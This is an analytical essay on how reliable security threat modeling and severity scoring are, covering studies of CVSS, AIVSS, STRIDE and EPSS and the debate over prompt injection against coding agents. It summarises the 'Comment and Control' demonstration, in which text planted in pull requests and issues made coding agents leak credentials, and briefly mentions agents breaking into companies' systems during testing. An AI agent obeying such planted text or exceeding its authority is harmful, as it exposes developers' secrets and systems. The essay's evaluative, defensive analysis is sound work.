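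Averaging several analysts' answers reduces this kind of variation, but it can't remove a mistake that most of them share. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts ranked a set of attack routes. Individual experts ranked the same route very differently, and some groups agreed among themselves much more than others, but pooling their answers gave steadier rankings. Many organisations already share the work, since the median participant in the CVSS survey said that three people usually take part in an evaluation.

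### Education and experience

Training makes people more accurate at CVSS scoring, but the benefit of long experience is less clear. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) compared 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students who had studied security for three or four years, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. None had used version 3 of CVSS. After a short seminar, they had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws from brief written descriptions. The researchers counted an answer as an error if it differed from the answer given by the expert group that maintains CVSS.

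People with security knowledge had roughly 30% to 60% lower odds of making an error than the untrained students. The professionals were no more accurate than the security students, except in judging whether an attack needs another person's involvement. Both groups of students got that wrong 45% of the time, and the professionals 28%. Professionals who knew about attack techniques made far fewer errors in judging how complex an attack is and where it comes from. Each additional year of experience reduced the professionals' errors on user involvement and required access by about 20%.

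Wunder and colleagues found that participants with more years of CVSS experience did not score more accurately. Participants did better if they consulted the official documents while scoring, yet about 30% had never read them. Together, the personal factors explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy. The two studies are compatible, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose inputs that confuse experienced users.

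An analyst's confidence is a poor substitute for training or documentation. In the 2018 experiment, for example, an untrained student who got all seven inputs wrong reported being confident, while a security student who made one mistake was unsure.

### Newer results on AI systems

The highest agreement was in Aviv and colleagues' August 2026 study of a payment protocol for AI agents. One rater had already scored the protocol's threats with AIVSS, OWASP's severity score for agents. Eight other people from universities and industry then rated a sample of 25 threats, including some close to the boundary between Medium and High. All eight rated five of the threats, and four of them rated each of the other 20. The raters answered the eleven CVSS questions and rated the ten characteristics of the agent, and the researchers calculated the scores from their answers.

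Pairs of raters put a threat in the same severity band 92.3% of the time. With quadratic weights, alpha was 0.80 and AC2 was 0.98. The raters also matched the original rater's band in 111 of 120 ratings. With only 25 threats, the uncertainty depends heavily on the statistic used. The 95% confidence interval is 0.52 to 0.98 for alpha and 0.96 to 1.00 for AC2. The agreement is clearly better than chance, but alpha's interval is too wide to show whether it is moderate or nearly perfect.

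Raters can also agree on a threat's severity band while disagreeing on the answers that produced it. The study used version 0.5 of AIVSS, in which a half-point change to one of the agent's ten characteristics moves the score by about 0.24. A threat that scores 5.5 would still be Medium if another rater marked five of those characteristics half a point higher. Aviv and colleagues report agreement on the bands but do not report whether raters agreed on the individual answers.

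*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a method meant to remove the assessor's discretion. An assessor looks in specified files of a software project for evidence of safeguards, such as automatic scanning for known flaws, and scores each safeguard from 0 to 3. The method then applies fixed rules to calculate how feasible various attacks are, so the same scores always produce the same result.

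Scores still vary between assessors. Two assessors independently scored 15 safeguards in each of two open-source AI projects and gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%). In half of those matches, both gave a score of 0. All but one of the 12 disagreements were by a single level. Kappa was 0.41 with no partial credit, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights, so a reader who sees only the last figure could easily overestimate how often the assessors agreed.

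The exception was one project's scanning for known flaws, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. The assessors tended to disagree when a project's documents described a practice but no file showed that anyone enforced it. Huang and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to change the final results much, because most are small. Their case would be stronger if they had run the rules on both assessors' scores and compared the results.

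An older study, *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), found far less agreement. It tested a tool that helps people foresee harms from AI applications they are designing, such as a maths tutor or a program that detects abusive text. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI judged 989 possible harms, three raters to each, by stating how strongly they agreed that the harm was likely and that it would be severe. The raters agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, with an average weighted kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

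Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters' backgrounds and personal experience shaped their answers, and say that more or better raters would not solve the problem. Many of the harms were social rather than technical, so the results are weak evidence about how security analysts would rate a specific attack. But likelihood is also the judgment about coding agents on which people differ most.

### What explains the spread

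The four studies differ in several ways that could affect agreement.

| Study | Examples for the raters | What the raters knew about the system | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wunder and colleagues | None supplied | A brief description of each flaw | Five severity bands | 42% of pairs, on four flaws |
| Aviv and colleagues | Two practice threats | A detailed model, with one architecture chosen for each threat | Severity bands | 92.3% of pairs |
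| Huang and colleagues | Examples for each safeguard | One fixed version of each project | Four levels | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues | None reported | The application's prompt and a short context | Four levels | Kappa of 0.14 and 0.09 |

Coarse bands can't be the main explanation for agreement, because the CVSS users and the Farsight raters disagreed a great deal on coarse scales too. Having analysts assess the same system isn't sufficient either. Huang and colleagues specified the exact version of each project and which files to read, but their assessors still differed on 40% of the scores.

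Practice examples probably help, since they show raters how to interpret an ambiguous question. Settled conventions may have a similar effect. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined organisations that publish CVSS scores in the US database and found that Oracle gave consistent scores to its many flaws with identical descriptions. This is weak evidence, because an organisation can copy its earlier score when it reuses a description. None of these studies varied only the practice examples, so the size of the examples' effect is unknown.

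Differing assumptions explain another part of the spread in scores. When Wunder and colleagues asked participants how they usually rate the harm from an attack, 65 said they considered the reasonable worst case, which is the official rule, and 121 said they considered a realistic scenario. For flaws that attackers can exploit only if the system has a particular configuration, 92 participants followed the official rule and assumed that the system was already configured that way, while 65 assumed that the attacker would first have to configure it. Because of these choices, two people who understand a flaw equally well could still score it differently.

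The dispute over coding agents involves the same choices. Willison advises assuming the worst case, that an attacker fully controls the agent, while defenders of auto mode consider what usually happens. Analysts will also rate an attack differently depending on whether they assume that the developer has configured a sandbox.

Aviv and colleagues removed much of this freedom by telling the raters which architecture to assume and fixing both of the AIVSS multipliers. The raters therefore scored every threat on the assumption that researchers had demonstrated the attack and that no safeguards were in place. But practitioners disagree about how strong a safeguard auto mode is, and that judgment alone can change a threat's severity band. The study therefore shows that people can score agents consistently once they share these assumptions, but not that they would choose the same assumptions themselves.

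The researchers also kept the raters from working backwards by not showing them a score or having them choose a band. One participant in the CVSS survey, by contrast, admitted to selecting an implausible answer to force a Low score. Someone who already believes that prompt injection is critical, or overblown, could likewise choose AIVSS answers to fit that belief.

### Whether teams list the same threats

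In all these studies, people rated items on a list they were given, but an analyst modeling a coding agent has to draw up the list. There is much less evidence on whether independent teams would find the same threats in the same system.

Kappa is a poor measure of whether two analysts find the same threats, because it requires a fixed set of cases that both judged, and nobody can count the threats that both missed. Researchers can instead divide the number of threats on both lists by the number on either, but they first have to decide when two differently worded threats are the same, which can change the result a great deal. The automated STRIDE tool that Aviv and colleagues tested covered two-thirds of their list when partial matches were included and 40% when they were excluded.

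Their check of the threats the tool missed also illustrates the problem with raw agreement. Before settling their differences, the two outside annotators had given the same label to 15 of the 16 threats, or 94%. But one of them had labelled all 16 as valid and distinct, so kappa is zero. With so few threats and so little variety in the labels, kappa gives almost no information about how well the annotators would agree on a more mixed set.

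Some experiments are not designed to test whether analysts agree. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) proposes testing how well people can tell valid threats from invalid ones. Every participant receives the same diagram and list of threats, partly because earlier participants had found it hard to draw a diagram themselves. This makes the answers easier to compare, but it removes drawing the diagram and listing the threats, two steps at which real analysts could diverge.

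The 96 threat models that Van Landuyt and Joosen collected come closer to showing whether analysts agree, because the participants all listed threats for the same system. The researchers analysed the 640 assumptions in those models rather than how far the lists of threats overlapped. Measuring the overlap would show how much a company gains by asking a second team to examine the same diagram. If two teams' lists overlapped little, a single team's threat model would probably be missing a lot.

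### Agreement and accuracy

Low agreement among analysts is a better reason to distrust their ratings than high agreement is to trust them. When a question has one right answer and analysts disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. But if eight raters share a mistaken belief about how agents work, they will agree on the wrong answers, and practice examples can spread the researchers' own mistakes to all the raters.

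Even studies of accuracy often measure agreement with a particular group of experts. The 2018 experiment compared its participants with the maintainers of CVSS. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, also used the maintainers' judgments to test the CVSS formula. Twelve maintainers compared the severity of 66 types of flaw, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US database, and the researchers merged their judgments by a vote. Scores from the formula were on average only 0.13 points from the nearest set of scores consistent with the merged judgments, so the formula represents its maintainers' opinion well. The study did not set out to test whether flaws with higher scores go on to do more harm.

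A severity score also leaves out much of what people mean by risk. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS, which measures how bad an attack would be, with other scoring systems on the same flaws. One of these was EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the near future. After the scores were sorted into bands, kappa between CVSS and EPSS was 0.00 and alpha was −0.45. Both systems could still be right, because they measure different things. Similarly, two analysts who both rate a prompt injection as High may still disagree about whether anyone will attempt it.

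## Whether threat models anticipate the incidents that occur

A list of threats that every analyst agrees on may still leave out the attack that happens. Researchers can judge a threat-modeling method by whether its users find the threats experts would find, find the threats that matter most, or foresee what attackers later do. Companies care most about foreseeing attacks, but most studies compare analysts' lists with an expert's list because researchers can do this immediately, while a predicted attack may take years to happen or never happen.

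### Students' lists against an expert's list

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), observed 57 master's students who used STRIDE on a system for publishing newspapers online. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams. Each team drew a data-flow diagram, searched it for threats using Microsoft's catalogue, and had about ten days to hand in a graded report. The teams found an average of 1.8 valid threats per person-hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.

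The student teams' average precision was 0.81 and their average recall was 0.36, so most of the threats they reported were valid, but they missed nearly two-thirds of the valid threats. Most teams' recall was below the average. One team found 53 of the 55 valid threats, while half of the teams found a quarter or less. Teams that worked longer did not find more. The students generally didn't realise how much they had missed, although teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them.

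In the third year, 16 other students analysed a version of the system with logins and access controls. Their precision was 0.76 and their recall 0.31, close to the earlier results, but they found only 0.5 valid threats per hour.

Two of the researchers wrote the answer key by deciding which entries in Microsoft's catalogue applied to the system. In the first two years they marked the reports separately and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the threats. They accepted a threat only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, so a team that thought of a realistic new kind of attack would have lost marks for it. The recall figure therefore shows how much of the catalogue the students covered, and a real publisher might suffer an attack that isn't in it. The researchers also gave a trivial threat the same weight as a devastating one.

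Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested two ways of applying STRIDE: examining each element of the diagram by itself and examining pairs of elements that interact. Examining pairs seems better suited to prompt injection, because a malicious issue does nothing until an agent reads it. The experiment found a difference in recall between the two methods, but no significant difference in precision or in valid threats per hour.

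*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* repeated the comparison in 2022 but didn't measure recall. Its 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, had about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system.

| Experiment | How the students searched | Valid threats per team-hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, teams of three to five | Element by element | 4.35 | 0.62 |
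| 2018, teams of three to five | Pairs of elements | 3.27 | 0.58 |
| 2022, mostly teams of two | Element by element | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| 2022, mostly teams of two | Pairs of elements | 3.57 | 0.43 |

The element-by-element teams did slightly better in 2018 and slightly worse in 2022, so chance could easily explain both results. The 2022 study also tested whether the two variants were equally good, but did not establish that they were.

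Precision fell from about 0.8 in the newspaper study to about 0.4 in the replication, even though both groups used STRIDE. The marking probably explains some of the gap. In 2022 the researchers counted a threat as wrong if the students had left out the description or an assumption, even if they had named the right element and category. One team listed 70 threats and got 63 wrong, mostly for this reason. The students also had much less time than those in the newspaper study, and they passed as long as they took part. One researcher made the answer key by merging the keys from the 2018 experiment, then agreed on a final version with a colleague. A company can't assume its own staff would achieve the precision found in either study.

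### Whether analysts find the most serious threats

A team that misses most of the possible threats may still do well if it finds the serious ones. In ordinary STRIDE, analysts go through the whole diagram and rank the threats at the end. A variant called eSTRIDE tries to focus on serious threats by having analysts first decide which assets matter and what could go wrong with them, then follow those assets through the diagram. If a truck maker worries about someone altering its software but not about someone reading it, its analysts can skip threats that only reveal the software.

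Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE and eSTRIDE at two automotive companies in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*. At each company, one small team applied STRIDE and another applied eSTRIDE to the same system. The analysts at one company did this kind of work routinely, while those at the other were new to it.

| Team | Valid threats | High-priority threats among them | Time taken |
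|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, STRIDE | 12 | 4 | 3 h 50 min |
| Experienced, eSTRIDE | 13 | 8 | 5 h 10 min |
| Novices, STRIDE | 40 | 6 | 7 h |
| Novices, eSTRIDE | 32 | 15 | 5 h 45 min |

The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats. Extra time might explain this at the company with experienced analysts, but not at the other, where the eSTRIDE team finished sooner. But each company had only one team per method, so the eSTRIDE teams may simply have had better analysts.

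The researchers also had a stake in the result, since they had designed eSTRIDE. They supervised the sessions and decided which threats were valid and how serious each was, checking unclear cases with the companies. The experienced STRIDE team gave 73% of its threats the same priority as the researchers did, but the novices did so for only 32%. The researchers lowered half of the novices' priorities, typically from high to medium. A company that relied on its novices' rankings would therefore have put effort into many threats that the researchers considered less urgent.

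At each company in the study, the two teams' lists overlapped only partly. At the company with experienced analysts, the teams had six threats in common out of the 19 valid ones they found between them. At the company with novices, they had 14 in common out of 58. The teams used different methods, which explains some of the difference, but at the novices' company each team missed high-priority threats that the other found. The STRIDE team missed 11 and the eSTRIDE team missed two. A company that commissions a single threat model should expect it to leave out threats that a second team would catch.

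### The field study in New York

Nobody checked whether attackers later carried out any of the threats identified for the newspaper system, the home monitor or the trucks. *The Battle for New York* (2018) came closer to such a check. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modeling to 25 employees of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems, and then examined 120 days of the organisation's security records.

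The employees learned a method called Center of Gravity, which comes from military planning. An analyst identifies the asset that everything else depends on, works out what could disable it and who could cause that, and plans defences. After an hour's class, each participant applied the method to their own job, which took 37 minutes on average. Together they proposed 147 defensive measures. By their own account, about a third were new and another third improved on something the city already did. Two of the organisation's senior leaders jointly judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats the participants had identified, and that 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately.

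The city adopted many of the proposals, and the researchers measured the results of three:

- Staff added a second login step to 80 accounts. Over the 120 days, someone abroad tried to take over seven privileged accounts, and the new step stopped five of these attempts. A lockout after wrong passwords stopped the other two.
- Staff installed monitoring software on 1,331 computers that nobody had been monitoring. It detected 541 intrusion attempts, and the city's security supplier confirmed that they were real. It rated 59 of them critical.
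- The city invited outside researchers to look for flaws in one of its web services for 24 hours. They found three that the city hadn't known about.

These real benefits came from about two hours of each employee's time. The results also show that attackers were active in places the employees had identified as poorly defended. But the study had no comparison group. Monitoring software on any 1,331 unmonitored computers in a large city government would probably have detected some attacks, so the 541 attempts don't show that the employees chose the right computers. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that many of the proposals were straightforward, such as the extra login step, and an experienced consultant might have recommended them without a threat model.

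The researchers measured what the new defences caught. They didn't report how many attacks used routes that none of the 25 employees had thought of, so the study can't provide a recall figure for real incidents. Nor did they count how many predicted threats never materialised, which they would need to calculate precision. They describe their work as the first structured evaluation of threat modeling in a large organisation. Neither this study nor the STRIDE studies tracked a complete list of threats to see which ones attackers carried out.

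### CVSS and EPSS as forecasts

Forecasts about published software flaws are easier to test, because there are more than a hundred thousand such flaws and attackers exploit some every day. Many companies decide what to fix first using CVSS scores, which measure how severe a flaw is but not how likely attackers are to exploit it. EPSS forecasts that likelihood for the next 30 days, using data on past attacks.

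FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains the CVSS and EPSS scores, compared the two in its description of the EPSS model. It took the scores of about 139,000 flaws on 1 October 2023 and found that attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of them, or 2.8%, during the next 30 days.

| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all flaws chosen | Share of chosen flaws that attackers tried (precision) | Share of attacked flaws that were chosen (recall) |
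|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7.0 or more | 57% | 4% | 82% |
| EPSS estimate of 10% or more | 2.7% | 65% | 63% |

A high CVSS score was a poor predictor of attack, since attackers tried 4% of the high-scoring flaws and 2.8% of all flaws. Its recall was good mainly because more than half of all flaws had high scores. EPSS flagged far fewer flaws, and attackers tried most of the flaws it flagged, but it missed more than a third of those they went on to try. FIRST was testing its own product, and it counted attempts rather than damage. Still, the comparison shows that forecasters can predict attacks when they have plenty of past attacks to learn from.

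Threat models do not anticipate prompt injection incidents. EPSS, which estimates how likely a software flaw is to be exploited, covers only flaws listed in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities, and vendors often fix weaknesses in agents without creating a CVE entry. There are also far too few known attacks that used planted text against coding agents to train a similar forecasting model. An analyst who scores an agent with CVSS or AIVSS therefore gets a severity rating but no tested forecast.

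### The system card that "predicted" an attack

In April 2026, VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* described Comment and Control, a demonstration in which the security researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues used text in pull requests and issues to make agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub leak credentials. The affected Anthropic product was Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code changes for security flaws. The headline also said that one vendor's system card had predicted the leak. According to the article, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged that Claude Code Security Review is "not hardened against prompt injection".

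The dates suggest that Anthropic made this forecast after the attack had been demonstrated, which makes it less impressive. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* dates the card 16 April. Guan's own account, in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), is dated 15 April. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* says that Guan published on a Wednesday, which fits the 15th. However, Security Boulevard (2026) puts Guan's disclosure and the release of Opus 4.7 on the same day.

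Even if the card came out a few hours earlier, Anthropic already knew about the attack because Guan had reported it privately. Anthropic had replied that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", almost the same words that VentureBeat quotes from the card. The card therefore disclosed a known weakness rather than predicting one.

The documentation for Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* now has a similar warning and tells people to use the product only on pull requests they trust. According to Guan, Anthropic added security advice to its documentation in response to the report, so this warning probably isn't a prediction either. It is still useful, because maintainers can avoid the attack by not running the product on strangers' pull requests. But it doesn't show how many maintainers ignore the advice or how often attackers target them.

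GitHub's response shows that people can know about a weakness and still disagree about its importance. GitHub first closed Guan's report, calling the problem "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". After Guan supplied more evidence, GitHub reopened the report, paid a $500 reward and described the cause as a limitation it had already identified. Anthropic rated the weakness in its own product 9.4 out of 10, or Critical, and paid $100. The products differ, so the ratings didn't have to match. But GitHub already knew about the problem, so a more complete list of threats wouldn't have changed its view of the risk.

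### Why naming a kind of attack is a weak prediction

A developer deciding whether to run an agent outside a sandbox needs to know how often prompt injection happens and how much damage it does, not just that it is possible. An insurer likewise has to know how many houses burn down each year and what they cost to rebuild before it can set a premium.

A prediction is stronger the more it rules out. STRIDE's six categories are so broad that nearly any attack fits at least one of them, so saying that STRIDE covers an attack conveys little. A long list of specific threats has a similar weakness. Scandariato and colleagues calculated that a team applying the catalogue to every element of its newspaper diagram would have listed 214 threats on average. If an attacker later carried out one of them, the list would have included that attack, but also 213 threats that had not happened.

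Broad lists of risks look more useful in hindsight than they were. The Cline compromise involved prompt injection, excessive permissions, stolen credentials and a tampered software release, so almost any list of AI risks could look like a prediction of it afterward. But a list that mentioned all four without ranking them would have given Cline's maintainers little help in deciding beforehand what to fix first. People also tend to remember the warnings that came true, and articles rarely discuss system card warnings about weaknesses that nobody exploited.

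Adnan Khan's private report to Cline was a much stronger prediction, because it identified the system, the entry point and the credentials at risk four weeks before the attack. But the attacker seems to have copied Khan's method, so the report isn't independent evidence of foresight.

Good threat models are also hard to test, because if analysts foresee an attack and the company blocks it, no incident occurs and the prediction can look like a false alarm. Stevens and colleagues partly avoided this by counting the attempts that the new defences stopped. A fair test for coding agents would have to do the same. Researchers would collect threat models from many projects and keep them unchanged, record every attempted attack over the following years, and have people who hadn't seen the models describe each attack. They could then compare how many of the attacks each model had listed with how many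 a generic list such as OWASP's *Top 10* would have covered.

A test of whether threat models anticipate attacks would have to be large, because attacks are rare. If attackers target one project in 1,000 each year, researchers would have to follow 5,000 projects for two years to see about ten attacks. That would be enough to identify a method that misses nearly all attacks, but not enough to tell a good method from a slightly better one.

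### Willison's forecast for 2026

Simon Willison's forecast of a "challenger disaster" in coding-agent security has a deadline, so it can prove wrong, unlike a list of threat categories. Willison restated it on 8 August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default. The phrase suggests a catastrophe visible enough to force the whole industry to respond, as NASA did after losing the shuttle. But it doesn't specify how much damage would count, or whether the cause has to be prompt injection.

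As of 5 December 2026, the forecast has not clearly come true. The Cline compromise is the closest match among the known attacks that used planted text, but it led to no reported theft or damage on users' machines. The July 2026 testing incidents, in which agents broke into real companies' systems, were more alarming, and they could arguably qualify if any security disaster caused by agents counts. But they involved no prompt injection, the danger that worries Willison most. An attack that has not yet been discovered could also change this assessment.

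If 2026 ends without a disaster, that will be modest evidence for the view that the risk is acceptable. Suppose that people who call the risk serious put the chance of a disaster that year at 50%, and people who call it acceptable put it at 5%. Someone who began the year thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should still give the first group about a 34% chance of being right after a year without a disaster. A disaster would be much stronger evidence and would raise that chance to about 91%.

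Willison didn't attach a probability to the forecast, so nobody can work out how much a miss should count against his judgment. A year without a disaster would count heavily against it if he thought one was almost certain, but much less if he thought one was only slightly more likely than not, since such forecasts should fail nearly half the time. He and his critics could learn more from 2027 if they wrote down probabilities in advance for several smaller events, such as an attack through planted text that steals credentials from at least 100 developers.
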